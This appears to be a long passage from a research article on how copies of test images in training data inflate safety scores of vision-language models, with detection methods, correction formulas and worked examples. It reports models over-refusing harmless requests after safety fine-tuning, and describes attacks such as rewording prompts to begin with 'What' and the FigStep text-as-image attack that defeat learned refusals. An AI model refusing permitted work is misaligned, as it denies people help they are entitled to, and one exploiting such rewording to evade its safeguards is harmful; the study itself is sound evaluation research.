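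The effect of copies alone is probably smaller than 5.4 points. The researchers found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for only 3.1% of the test drawings, so most of the 8.3 million images they removed must have been other pictures, including many different drawings of the same kinds of object. Learning from those pictures counts as generalisation rather than contamination.

Comparing test items with each other would have given a very different impression. Before the removal, a CLIP model recognised up to 69% of the drawings that had duplicates in its training data, but only 35% of those that had no similar image there. Memorisation may explain some of this 34-point gap, but drawings with many similar images are also likely to be more typical and easier to recognise.

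The researchers also compared ways of choosing which 50, 100 or 150 million images to remove. Removing the images most similar to a test reduced accuracy on it far more than removing the same number at random, while removing the least similar images had comparatively little effect. The choice of images can therefore affect accuracy more than the number removed, so retraining experiments need a control group of similar images as well as a random one.

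### What is missing for safety benchmarks

None of these studies reports a contamination rate for a multimodal safety benchmark such as VLGuard, MSTS or VLSBench. The closest result is the CLIP team's check of Hateful Memes, which found no overlap. But Facebook published the memes after OpenAI had collected CLIP's training data, so this result doesn't apply to newer models, such as those trained on FineVision, which includes most of the memes.

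Overlap rates for whole training sets can't fill this gap, because safety benchmarks are so small. VLSBench's images and VLGuard's 1,000 test images total 2,957. If FineVision contained one copy of each, they would make up 0.017% of its images. A developer could have trained on both benchmarks in full without visibly changing the overlap rate.

The capability results suggest that a copy's effect on a score depends on the text attached to it. Captions that didn't name a country gave CLIP little help on Country211, and ResNet-50's accuracy depended heavily on whether the training and test labels agreed. A test photograph that appears in training with a refusal may therefore affect a safety score more than one with an ordinary caption, but none of these experiments included refusals.

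A few copies could also have a large effect on a small benchmark. If 20 of the 200 photographs in MSTS appeared in training with refusals, and this lowered the attack success rate on those items by 50 percentage points, the overall rate would fall by 0.10 × 50, or 5 points. That could reverse the ranking of two models whose true rates differ by 3 points.

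## Testing for contamination when the training data is closed

Copy detection needs the training images, or at least hashes or descriptors computed from them, and most developers of leading models release neither. An outsider can still read what the developer discloses, look for signs of memorisation in the model's answers, or use test images that the model can't have trained on.

### What developers disclose

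Leading developers usually publish a system card, a report on how they tested a new model. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it drops any training example containing an image whose perceptual hash matches that of an image in a multimodal evaluation. The description doesn't specify the hash, the threshold, or whether image-based safety tests count as multimodal evaluations.

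Anthropic also found that the training data contained a large share of the images from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that draws on university exams and textbooks. These images came mainly from textbooks, homework-help sites and document crawls. Anthropic couldn't estimate the effect on the score, so it left the benchmark out of the card. It had filtered out the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in research papers, but most of the question-answer pairs were still in the training text. Anthropic rewrote 100 items so that the correct answers changed, and the model scored higher on the new versions. Anthropic concludes that memorisation contributed little, although this assumes the new versions were no easier than the originals.

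*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic discloses more about contamination than OpenAI and Google do in the cards it examined. The duplicate removal described in the Qwen3-VL report doesn't compare the training data with any test set.

Some developers of smaller models describe their decontamination method in full. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) computed a 64-bit pHash and a 64-bit dHash for every image and flagged training images within 5 bits of a test image. It then removed the 5,741 flagged images and the 35,649 training examples that used them.

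The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a check that also starts from a 64-bit pHash. The team counted the positions where both hashes have a 1, divided by the number where at least one does, and treated a result above 0.95 as a match. They present this as a way to find partial crops and local edits, but that is doubtful. Exactly half the bits in a standard pHash are 1, so two different hashes share at most 31 of 33 positions, or 0.94, and the rule would match only identical hashes.

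The Keye-VL team also published counts of matching training examples for six benchmarks, all of which measure capability. These counts don't give the share of test images affected, since several training examples can match the same test image. One open dataset had 3,056 examples that matched MMStar, which has 1,500 questions.

### Shuffled options and missing words

Song and colleagues developed MM-Detect, a pair of tests that need only the model's answers. For multiple-choice questions, MM-Detect shuffles the options so that the correct one moves. A model that memorised "B" as the answer may now get the question wrong.

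The other test uses image captions. Software paraphrases a caption by translating it into Chinese and back, then hides a key word in both versions. The model sees the image and fills in the missing word in each. If it succeeds only with the original wording, it may have memorised the caption.

MM-Detect has two measures. If *N* is the number of items, then

Δ = accuracy after the change − accuracy before it,

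Φ = (items answered correctly before the change but not after it) ÷ *N*.

A clearly negative Δ suggests that the model has memorised part of the benchmark, while Φ is meant to catch leaks that affect only some items. To check the method, Song and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without test items:

| Benchmark | Model | Before | After | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (multiple choice) | Clean | 61.4% | 61.5% | +0.1 |
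| ScienceQA (multiple choice) | Contaminated | 70.2% | 66.9% | −3.3 |
| NoCaps (captions) | Clean | 33.0% | 32.1% | −0.9 |
| NoCaps (captions) | Contaminated | 38.7% | 32.6% | −6.1 |

In tests of twelve models on five benchmarks, both open and proprietary models showed signs of contamination, mostly on older benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest drop on a multiple-choice set, with a Δ of −5.3 on ScienceQA's training questions and −2.4 on its test questions. On the newer MMStar, the model's Δ was +0.1.

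Many of the smaller drops could be due to chance. If a share *a* of answers changes from right to wrong and a share *b* from wrong to right, the standard error of Δ is √[(*a* + *b* − Δ²)/*N*]. For the 2,000 ScienceQA training questions, the standard error is about 1.1 points for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Claude's drop of 5.3 points is far larger than this, but LLaVA's drop of 1.1 points, which Song and colleagues class as minor leakage, is about equal to it.

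Φ is even harder to interpret, because a model that often guesses will have a high Φ without any contamination. Claude's Φ on MMStar was 15.9% even though its accuracy didn't fall, so about as many answers became right as became wrong.

Song and colleagues also tested whether the language models inside these systems had memorised test questions before being connected to an image encoder. They gave six of these language models MMStar's questions without the pictures and told them to say "I don't know" if unsure. Accuracy ranged from 3.4% for Yi-6B to 25.6% for LLaMA2-7B. Since the questions need the pictures, they take correct answers as a sign that the text was in the pretraining data.

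This is plausible but not conclusive. MMStar's questions usually have four options, so random guessing would give about 25.6%. Song and colleagues concluded from a separate check that the instruction suppresses lucky guesses, but it may not have worked on LLaMA2-7B. They also say that models built on more contaminated language models have a higher Φ, but the correlation across the six is only about 0.41, which could easily be due to chance. The risk is still real, and image decontamination can't remove it. DatologyAI acknowledges in *20/20 Vision Language Models* that its filter can't remove anything the language model memorised in its earlier training.

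Both MM-Detect tests change the text and leave the picture alone, so they are unlikely to detect image-only contamination.

### Changing the picture so that the answer changes

The test from Park and colleagues alters the picture instead. One of their examples is a photograph of a road with the question "What is the speed limit on this road?" They change the sign from 35 to 45, so a model that memorised the original answer gets the new version wrong. The procedure has four steps:

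1. Choose one of the wrong options at random as the new correct answer.
2. Have GPT-4o write a detailed caption for a picture in which that answer would be right.
3. Have an image generator redraw the picture from the caption, following the outlines of the original.
4. Discard any picture for which the question no longer has one clear answer.

The last step left 495 of MMStar's 1,500 images and 440 of the 765 in RealWorldQA, a test on everyday scenes. Clean models did better on the new images than on the originals, often because the generator made the important detail larger or clearer. Park and colleagues therefore count any drop in accuracy on the new images as a sign of contamination.

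They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B directly on the test items for one to three passes, and accuracy on the altered pictures fell every time. The table shows some of the LLaVA results, including a more realistic case in which they mixed RealWorldQA into about 665,000 ordinary training examples.

| Benchmark | Model | Original | Altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | Clean | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 |
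| MMStar | Trained once on the test | 52.5% | 44.2% | −8.3 |
| MMStar | Trained three times on the test | 54.3% | 38.2% | −16.2 |
| RealWorldQA | Clean | 52.1% | 56.4% | +4.3 |
| RealWorldQA | Test mixed into ordinary training data | 51.8% | 50.0% | −1.8 |

In the realistic case, the test items made up about 0.1% of the training data. The original score didn't rise, and the 1.8-point drop amounts to 8 of 440 questions, which could be chance. The contrast with the clean model's 4.3-point gain is more convincing, but an outsider testing a closed model has no clean version for comparison.

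The method also works with real photographs. NaturalBench has pairs of photographs for which the same question has different answers. After Park and colleagues trained LLaVA three times on one photograph from each pair, it scored 98.6% on those and 53.1% on the others. The clean model scored about 66% on both.

Earlier tests did much worse on the same contaminated models:

- **Replacing the wrong options with irrelevant ones.** This makes a question easier, so a model that doesn't improve may have memorised the answer. LLaVA models trained on MMStar still improved, by up to 21 points, so the test missed them.
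- **Asking the questions without pictures.** A contaminated model should do better than a clean one. But after three rounds of ordinary fine-tuning on MMStar, LLaVA's accuracy without pictures fell from 19.4% to 8.7%.
- **Rotating the options and requiring a correct answer every time.** Clean models also score lower under this rule, so there is no obvious threshold for contamination.

The picture test works only if the answer depends on the picture, and it can miss contamination if the new picture looks too different from the original. Park and colleagues found that problem in 3.4% of the altered MMStar images.

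### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular item was in a model's training data, usually from the probabilities the model assigns to words. The simplest version computes the average loss on a text of *n* tokens (words or parts of words), given the picture and the preceding text:

loss = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(token *i* | picture, earlier tokens).

An unusually low loss on a text suggests that the model trained on it. But a stock refusal has a low loss whether or not it appeared with a particular picture in training. A vision-language model that answers in text also assigns no probability to the picture, so the evaluator can only check the text that accompanied it. If the training data paired the test photograph with an unknown caption, the evaluator doesn't know which text to check. Many closed models also don't reveal the token probabilities needed to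 calculate the loss.

Song and colleagues found probability-based methods less useful after instruction tuning, because the differences between tokens become less pronounced. Park and colleagues tested a method that compares the likelihood of the original text with that of shuffled versions, where a low *p*-value suggests memorisation. On MMStar, three rounds of ordinary fine-tuning on the test should have lowered LLaVA's *p*-value, but it rose from 0.201 to 0.238. The *p*-value for the supposedly clean Qwen2-VL-7B was 0.006. At a conventional cutoff of 0.05, the method would have missed the contamination in LLaVA and flagged Qwen2-VL-7B, which would be a false positive unless Qwen's developers had already trained on MMStar.

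A variant called PaCoST compares a model's confidence in its answers to original and paraphrased questions. In *MMBench-Live*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it to compare the capability benchmark MMBench with a new version they had generated. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was more confident on the original wording than on paraphrases by 0.0118 for MMBench and 0.0060 for the new version. Both differences were statistically significant. But Qwen2.5-VL can't have memorised the new questions, because models released after it, including GPT-5 Mini, wrote them. About half of the apparent signal on MMBench may therefore be unrelated to contamination.

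These results make membership inference weak evidence about whether a model trained on any single safety item. The evaluator would need comparable items that the model certainly didn't train on, and even then a difference might come from the wording rather than from training.

### Which tests work on safety items

Most safety items are open-ended, so they have no answer options to shuffle. An evaluator could instead hide a word in the prompt, as in "Should I ___ all of this?", and compare how well the model fills the gap there and in a paraphrase. That might show that the model had memorised the prompt, but not that it had trained on the photograph or learned to refuse.

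The picture test is easier to adapt. The evaluator can change whether the request is dangerous instead of changing the correct option. If the evaluator replaces the bleach with apple juice and keeps everything else the same, a model that has memorised a refusal for this photograph may refuse again, while one that relies on recognising the bleach should answer normally.

A refusal could also come from general caution, so the evaluator needs new photographs of other products for comparison. One possible measure is

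signal = refusal rate on harmless edits of test images − refusal rate on harmless edits of new images.

The contamination signal is a model's refusal rate on harmless edits of test images minus its refusal rate on harmless edits of comparable new images. Rates of 40% and 15% give a signal of 25 percentage points, while 40% on both gives a signal of zero and means the model is overcautious. Nobody appears to have validated this measure on deliberately contaminated safety models, so a high value would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of contamination.

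### SDEval and the problem of difficulty

*SDEval* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that rewrites existing safety benchmarks. It can paraphrase the prompt, replace words, add typos or mix languages. It can also flip or redraw the picture, add objects to it, or change its style. GPT-4o checks that redrawn pictures keep the essential content.

The main results come from the two most influential changes. One replaces up to five words in the prompt. The other, FigStep, is a known attack that turns the written request into an image. The table shows the safety rate on VLSBench and the share of perfect answers on MLLMGuard, another safety benchmark. Higher scores are safer on both.

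| Model | VLSBench, original | VLSBench, rewritten | MLLMGuard, original | MLLMGuard, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.4% | 55.1% | 43.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.5% | 52.8% | 40.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.3% | 44.3% | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| InternVL3-78B | 13.8% | 8.5% | 39.0% | 21.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6% | 3.3% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

SDEval interprets the lower scores as a sign that models had memorised safe answers. But the rewritten tests are also harder, and a successful attack would lower the score even of a model with no knowledge of the benchmark.

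LLaVA-1.5 is a useful control because it came out in 2023, a year before VLSBench, so it can't have memorised the benchmark's prompts or the images generated for it. Its safety rate still fell by half, a larger proportional drop than for any newer model in the comparison. Difficulty alone can therefore produce drops of this kind.

The results for single changes support the same conclusion. InternVL-Chat-V1.5 gave perfect answers to 40.2% of the original MLLMGuard items. Adding an instruction to answer step by step lowered this to 31.0%, although the picture and the question stayed the same. Flipping the picture, adding a border and distorting the colours lowered it only to 36.5%. Redrawing the picture lowered it to 26.1%, possibly because the model had memorised the original or because the danger was harder to see in the new one.

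Separating the two explanations requires a clean model that is otherwise similar. Lu, Miao and Lam (2024), in *Clean Evaluations on Contaminated Visual Language Models*, trained two versions of a small InternVL model on screenshots from video games, one of them with the test items included. They scored answers by word overlap with the expected answer, from 0 to 1:

| Test images | Clean model | Contaminated model | Difference |
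|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.625 | 0.787 | 0.16 |
| Colour channels swapped | 0.575 | 0.708 | 0.13 |
| Mirrored | 0.517 | 0.598 | 0.08 |
| Rotated by 150° | 0.428 | 0.488 | 0.06 |

Rotation lowered the contaminated model's score by 0.30 and the clean model's by 0.20, so about two-thirds of the contaminated model's drop would have occurred without contamination. The contaminated model still had an advantage of 0.06 after rotation, so rotation hadn't removed the effect of memorisation. Swapping the colour channels, which Lu, Miao and Lam recommend, left most of the advantage.

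Testers have no otherwise identical version of a closed model trained without the benchmark to compare it with. The best substitute is a group of models released before the benchmark, preferably with similar scores on the original test. If rewriting the test lowers their scores by 5 points and a newer model's by 15, memorisation becomes a more likely explanation, though the newer model may also be more sensitive to that particular change.

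### Private, new and regularly refreshed images

Keeping the test images private prevents contamination only until someone uses them. To test a closed model, an evaluator usually must send the images to the developer's servers, where the developer may store them. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, some evaluators withheld private prompts from Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data retention policy. Anthropic's filters also blocked some test prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so a safety score could partly measure a different model. A written agreement not to keep or train on the images would reduce the risk of contamination. Private tests are also harder for other researchers to check.

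Taking new photographs gives the clearest guarantee, for a first test, that the images aren't in the training data. If an evaluator photographs a bottle of bleach at home and doesn't publish the picture, no copy can be in the training data. This is practical for a benchmark of everyday photographs like MSTS, but much less so for hateful memes or photographs of violence. The new images may also be easier or harder than the old ones.

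Some benchmarks regularly replace old images with new ones. Liu and colleagues automated this for MMBench. Their system collects recent images, writes questions about them and checks the answers with separate vision tools. It produced 5,900 questions, and each update costs about $30 and takes one to two hours. Manual checks found that 96% of the sampled answers were correct, so roughly 240 questions may have wrong answers.

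The Google search accepts only images uploaded within the past year, but some of these may be reposts of older pictures, so they still need to be checked for copies in the training data wherever it is available.

Six models' average scores on the old and new versions had a correlation of 0.89. Liu and colleagues consider this a strength because it lets people compare results across versions. But if contamination had distorted the old ranking, a good replacement should change it. Six models are also too few to provide strong evidence either way, and the correlation for individual skills was only 0.52.

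A refreshed safety benchmark would take more work to check. Liu and colleagues can compare an answer with the output of an object detector or text reader, but no such tool can determine whether advice about a bottle of medicine is dangerous. A person, or a carefully tested model, would have to review the items.

### Matching without sharing the training data

A developer can also search its closed training data for an outside evaluator. The evaluator sends hashes or descriptors of the test images, and the developer compares them with those of its training images and reports the matches. For capability benchmarks, Wiedmann and colleagues have already published their matching software and the descriptors of the test images, which is most of what this requires. The PDQ hashes for a safety benchmark of 2,000 images would take up only 64 kilobytes.

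Hashes also help keep private images private. A PDQ hash reveals little more than the rough layout of a picture, while a descriptor finds more edited copies but may reveal more about the content. Revealing content doesn't matter for a public benchmark, so the evaluator can send descriptors or the images themselves.

The result depends on how reliable the search is, which an evaluator can test by adding control images without identifying them. The evaluator can measure recall with edited COCO photographs if the developer has disclosed that it trained on COCO, and can check for false matches with unpublished photographs. For each real match, the developer should also report what kind of text came with the image.

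A developer that runs the search itself has a commercial reason to report few matches, and control images can't prove that it searched every training stage. A trusted third party with access to the data could run the search instead and publish only the counts. Neither arrangement covers the training data of an image encoder from another company, unless that company runs the search too.

Developers that already filter their training data could do much of this with little extra work. Anthropic, for example, could cover a published safety benchmark by adding a few thousand hashes to its list, if they aren't there already. It could then report the number of matches next to the safety score in the system card.

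## Correcting and qualifying a reported safety gain

Once evaluators know which test images have copies in the training data, they can estimate how much those copies changed a safety score. If *c* is the share of test items with a match, then

overall score = *c* × score on matched items + (1 − *c*) × score on clean items.

Suppose a developer tests a vision-language model on 1,000 harmful items, each with its own image. Safety fine-tuning cuts the attack success rate from 40% to 12%, a gain of 28 percentage points. A search then finds copies of 150 of the test images in the fine-tuning data, so *c* is 0.15. The fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to 3 of those 150 items, or 2%. The other 117 of its 120 harmful answers come from the 850 items in the clean subset, where the attack success rate is 13.8%.

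The clean subset still contains the copies the search missed. Suppose a test with planted copies estimates the search's recall at 60%, and a manual review has removed every false match. The 150 matches are then 60% of about 250 contaminated items, which leaves about 100 in the clean subset. If the model answers those 100 as safely as it answers the matches, 2 of its answers are harmful. The other 750 items in the subset are uncontaminated and account for the remaining 115 harmful answers, a rate of 15.3%.

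| Items | Number | Harmful answers | Attack success rate | Gain from a 40% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 120 | 12.0% | 28.0 points |
| Matches found | 150 | 3 | 2.0% | 38.0 points |
| Clean subset | 850 | 117 | 13.8% | 26.2 points |
| Truly clean (estimated) | 750 | 115 | 15.3% | 24.7 points |

The gain therefore shrinks from 28 points to about 25, assuming that the original model had an attack success rate of 40% in every group. With recall *r*, the general formula is

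clean score = [overall score − (*c*/*r*) × score on matched items] ÷ (1 − *c*/*r*).

A recall of 90% would give 14.0%, and a recall of 40% would give 18.0%. The formula assumes that missed copies affect the model as much as those the search found. Missed copies tend to be more heavily edited, so the model may be less likely to recognise the test image from them. If they had no effect, the correct figure would be the clean subset's 13.8%. A careful report would give the range from 13.8% to 15.3%.

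### Sampling error

These percentages come from a limited number of items, so each needs a confidence interval. For an attack success rate *p* measured on *n* items, the standard error is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of *p*. This gives 11.4% to 16.1% for the clean subset. For the corrected 15.3%, the interval is about 12.7% to 18.0%, even if the recall is exactly 60%. This formula is unreliable for the matched items because only 3 answers were harmful. The Wilson interval, which works better for small counts, gives 0.7% to 5.7%.

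The gain has its own confidence interval, which is narrower if the evaluator compares the two models item by item. Suppose fine-tuning fixed 240 of the 850 clean items and made 17 others worse. The net gain is 223 items, or 26.2 points, with a 95% interval of 23.0 to 29.5. If the two models had answered different sets of 850 items, the margin of error would have been 4.0 points instead of 3.2. When several items share an image, as in VLSBench, the evaluator should resample whole images rather than single items, because answers about the same image tend to be right or wrong together.

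The matched items seem to differ from the rest. Dropping them moved the attack success rate by 1.8 points, while dropping 150 items at random would typically move the rate on the remaining 850 by about 0.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) call the difference between the score on a whole benchmark and the score on its clean subset the estimated performance gain. They used it to compare ways of finding contamination in 13 text benchmarks, and they point out that it shows only a correlation.

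### Checking whether the matched items were easier

As on capability benchmarks, the matched items may simply be easier. The evaluator can check this by running the same two subsets through the model as it was before safety fine-tuning. The table shows two possible results, both consistent with an overall baseline of 40%.

| Original model's results | Matched items, before and after | Clean subset, before and after | Gain on the clean subset |
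|---|---|---|---|
| Matched items equally hard | 40% → 2% | 40% → 13.8% | 26.2 points |
| Matched items easier | 10% → 2% | 45.3% → 13.8% | 31.5 points |

If the matched items were easier, the gain on the clean subset is larger than the reported 28 points. Subtracting one subset's gain from the other's would be misleading, because a rate that starts at 10% can't fall by more than 10 points. Odds, the number of harmful answers divided by the number of safe ones, are a better comparison. If the matched items were easier, fine-tuning cut the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of 5.4 on the matched items and 5.2 on the clean ones, so there is no sign that the copies helped. If the two subsets were equally hard, it cut the odds by a factor of 33 on the matched items and only 4.2 on the clean ones.

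An evaluator can also keep the matched items and estimate how the model would have answered them if it had not trained on the copies. Suppose the fine-tuned model's 117 harmful answers on the clean subset were all to items that the original model also failed. If the matched items were as hard as the clean ones, the original model failed 340 clean items and 60 matched items. The fine-tuned model still fails 34% of those 340 clean items, so without the copies it would probably fail about 21 of the 60 matched items instead of 3. Its attack success rate on all 1,000 items would then be 13.8%, compared with 12.0% before the correction. If the matched items were easier, the same calculation gives 12.2%.

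Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, measured how well such corrections work. They used pairs of language models that differ only in whether test items had been added to the training data, so a perfect correction would recover the uncontaminated model's score. Each simulated test had 500 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 30% of them were contaminated. One correction gives less weight to items that the model appears to have memorised, which is similar to dropping them. Another also predicts how the model would have answered those items if it had not memorised them. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

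| Contaminated items | No correction | Less weight on memorised items | Answers also predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy each | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies each | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies each | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies each | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies each | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

Both corrections made the estimate worse when the contaminated items were easy, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway, and still left large errors when the items were hard. These results are for exact copies of text in a capability benchmark, but item difficulty poses the same problem for images and refusals.

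A developer can avoid guessing about difficulty by choosing the contaminated items at random. Wei and colleagues propose "spiking" the training data by deliberately adding some test items at known rates. Their test for memorisation needed only about 10 such items for calibration. The developer of a safety dataset could similarly add 50 randomly chosen test items to one fine-tuning run, leave them out of another, and compare the two models on those items.

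Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original isolates only the effect of safety fine-tuning. If copies of the evaluation images were in the pretraining data, they affected both models, so the original model's score is also contaminated. The evaluator should therefore list matches separately for each training stage.

### Which way the bias runs

In the worked example, contamination made the model look safer than it was, as one would expect if the copied images appeared in training with refusals. If they appeared with captions instead, contamination could have no effect or could make the model look less safe than it was. Suppose the fine-tuned model had given harmful answers to 22% of the matched items instead of 2%, because the captions had taught it to recognise the objects well enough to help. The clean subset's attack success rate would then be 10.2%, and the true gain would be almost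 30 points instead of 28.

An experiment by Ding and colleagues shows how much the text attached to an image matters. They fine-tuned models on VLGuard's images with two sets of answers. In the original set, most answers to unsafe examples are short refusals that begin with "I'm sorry". For the second set, a larger model rewrote those answers to explain the danger and then respond safely. They tested the fine-tuned models on MSSBench, which pairs the same request with one picture that makes it safe and another that makes it dangerous.

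| Model | Training answers | Correct in safe situations | Correct in dangerous situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None (original model) | 99.2% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Short refusals | 64.4% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Explanations | 91.2% | 23.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | None (original model) | 99.7% | 3.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Short refusals | 63.3% | 60.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Explanations | 88.3% | 35.4% |

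Both versions used the same training images, but models trained on the short refusals refused far more often, whether or not the situation was dangerous. Counting matching images would not detect this difference, because the count would be the same for both versions.

There is less evidence about captions. A caption can help on a capability test, as with the POPE photographs that also appear in COCO's training data. For safety, Hu and colleagues ran a small related test in which they replaced the pictures in 200 VLSBench items with written descriptions. Qwen2-VL-7B's safety rate rose from 16.0% to 22.5%, while InternVL2.5-8B's fell from 17.0% to 11.5%. With neither picture nor description, Qwen2-VL-7B's rate was higher still, at 29.5%. Information about what a picture shows can therefore make a model more or less safe. But these descriptions were part of the prompt, and training on captions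 may have a different effect.

Memorised refusals can also lead a model to refuse harmless questions about the same pictures. However, memorisation of particular pictures can't explain every refusal of a harmless request, because fine-tuned models also refuse such requests about images they have never encountered. After training on VLGuard's short refusals, the two models in the table refused 42% and 49% of MSSBench's safe requests when these were paired with a blank white image, and 18% and 38% when there was no image.

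### Hollow gains without copied images

A safety gain can also disappear under slightly different conditions even if no test image was in the training data. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B after fine-tuning on VLGuard had reduced its attack success rate on VLGuard's harmful test items from 64.25% to 0.23%. They reworded the requests to begin with "What", for example by replacing the opening word "Share", and gave the model three versions of each. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 54.98% of the items.

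The cause was a pattern in VLGuard's text. More than 80% of the safe training questions begin with "what", while "share" appears only in unsafe requests, so the model had partly learned to respond to the opening word. Paraphrases that didn't begin with "What" had little effect, which supports this explanation. Conversely, when harmless questions began with "Share", the model's refusal rate rose from 4.48% to 91.76%.

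Part of the gain remained after the rewording. Allowing three attempts raises any model's attack success rate, and the original model's rose from 64.25% to 90.27%. Under the same attack, fine-tuning still lowered the rate by 35 points, compared with 64 points on the original wording. With a single reworded attempt, it lowered the rate by 50 points, from 74.43% to 24.66%.

Visual leakage is a flaw in safety tests in which the text prompt reveals the danger in the image. In four benchmarks, Hu and colleagues found that almost every item a safety classifier flagged as harmful with its image was also flagged without it. In VLSafe, the classifier flagged 91.35% of all items with their images, and 91.08% of all items both with and without them. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on text-only safety data, its safety rate rose from 25.3% to 99.6% on VLSafe and from 50.6% to 96.4% on SafeBench.

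The prompts in VLSBench are designed not to reveal the danger. On this benchmark, the same text-only training raised LLaVA's safety rate only from 6.6% to 14.0%, while training with images and text raised it to between 21.3% and 35.5%, depending on the method. But text-only training did much better with a stronger model, Qwen2-VL-7B, raising its safety rate from 13.8% to 67.4%. That is about five-sixths of the gain from training on VLGuard's images and text.

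Text-only training is also a useful control for contamination, because its data contains no images that could duplicate those in the evaluation. If text-only training achieves most of a reported gain, that part of the gain doesn't require copied images. Copied images may still have contributed to the gain when the developer trained on them.

Some answers also count as safe only because they are useless. Chen and colleagues tried to fix the wording problem with unlearning, training that removes harmful knowledge instead of teaching refusals. One method kept the attack success rate at 10.18% after three reworded attempts. But 94% of that model's answers to the original requests were neither harmful nor refusals, because they were irrelevant. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of fine-tuned text models whose answers were too incoherent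 to judge reliably for safety.

Removing copied images would not fix any of these problems. An evaluator can distinguish them by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause of the gain | Change to the test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Copied images | New images of similar dangers, same wording | Most of the gain disappears |
| Pattern in the wording | Same images, new wording | Most of the gain disappears |
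| Danger stated in the prompt | Remove the image | The model still refuses |
| General over-refusal | Harmless requests with new images | The model often refuses |
| Incoherent answers | Ordinary questions about images | The answers are irrelevant or make no sense |

Each changed test should include the original model, because the change may also make the items harder, as in SDEval from Wang and colleagues.

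### Gains on a dataset's own test split

Many safety datasets include both a training split and a test split, and developers often report results on the test split. The table compares these results with results on unrelated tests. All figures are rates of harmful or incorrect answers, so lower is better.

| Training data and model | Dataset's own test split | Unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|
| VLGuard, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 64.3% → 0.2% | SPA-VL: 46.4% → 14.3% |
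| HoliSafe, Kimi-VL | 67.8% → 25.0% | MIS (hard items): 97.0% → 40.5%; MM-SafetyBench: 82.0% → 85.0% |
| SPA-VL, Qwen3.5-4B | 3.4% → 0.0% | MSSBench: 46.5% → 47.2%; XSTest: 9.8% → 22.9% |

The VLGuard figures come from Chen and colleagues. Fine-tuning removed almost all harmful answers on VLGuard's own test and about two-thirds of those on SPA-VL. But the model's refusals of harmless SPA-VL questions rose from 14.7% to 68.7%, so part of the SPA-VL improvement probably came from refusing more questions, whether or not they were harmful.

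*Reading, Not Manipulating* reports mixed HoliSafe results. Fine-tuning helped almost as much on the hard MIS items as on HoliSafe, which is good evidence that the model learned something general. But fine-tuning didn't help on MM-SafetyBench, and refusals of harmless HoliSafe requests rose from 3.0% to 28.5%.

In the third case, *SafeRI* reports results for preference training, which teaches a model to favour safer answers. Before training, Qwen3.5-4B already answered 96.6% of SPA-VL's harmful test items safely, so its perfect score afterwards is only a small improvement. The rise in errors on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, is more informative. The same training reduced the larger Qwen3.5-9B's errors on MSSBench from 47.7% to 42.2% and raised its errors on XSTest only from 9.5% to 13.1%.

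A larger gain on a dataset's own test split doesn't prove contamination. The training and test items usually share categories, phrasing and a style of answer, which a model can learn without any copied images. The unrelated test may also be harder. The same uncertainty affects text-only research. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten models that screen text for harmful content. It reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts and suggests that the guardrails' training data may have been contaminated, but performance could also have dropped because the new prompts were harder or simply different.

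An evaluator should compare matched and clean items within the dataset's own test split to see how much of a gain comes from copied images. Those items share categories and phrasing, so they differ less in other ways than items from two separate benchmarks do. A gain that appears on the clean items but not on an unrelated test suggests the model learned the dataset's style.

### Whether a small overlap matters

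The correction formula gives an upper limit on how much a few copies can improve a score. The effect is largest when the model gives no harmful answers to the contaminated items. The attack success rate on the clean items is then the overall rate divided by 1 − *c*. For an overall rate of 12%, this is 12.1% if 1% of the items are contaminated, 14.1% if 15% are, and 16.0% if 25% are. Even if the search in the worked example missed 100 copies, the rate on the truly clean items can't be higher than 16%. If the original model's rate on the clean items was also 40%, contamination that improved the model's answers to test items with copies could explain at most 4 points of the 28-point gain.

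This limit doesn't cover improvements on the clean items, such as those from a refusal habit the model learned from the copies. Wei and colleagues consider such effects part of generalisation and don't correct for them. That is reasonable if the improvement carries over to real use, but a habit that helps only on one benchmark is still a problem.

There is good evidence that some overlap is harmless. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its language models, estimates that 52% of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, was contaminated, with virtually no effect on the score. In the simulations by Wei and colleagues, the error was only 1.8 points when 30% of the test items each appeared once in the training data.

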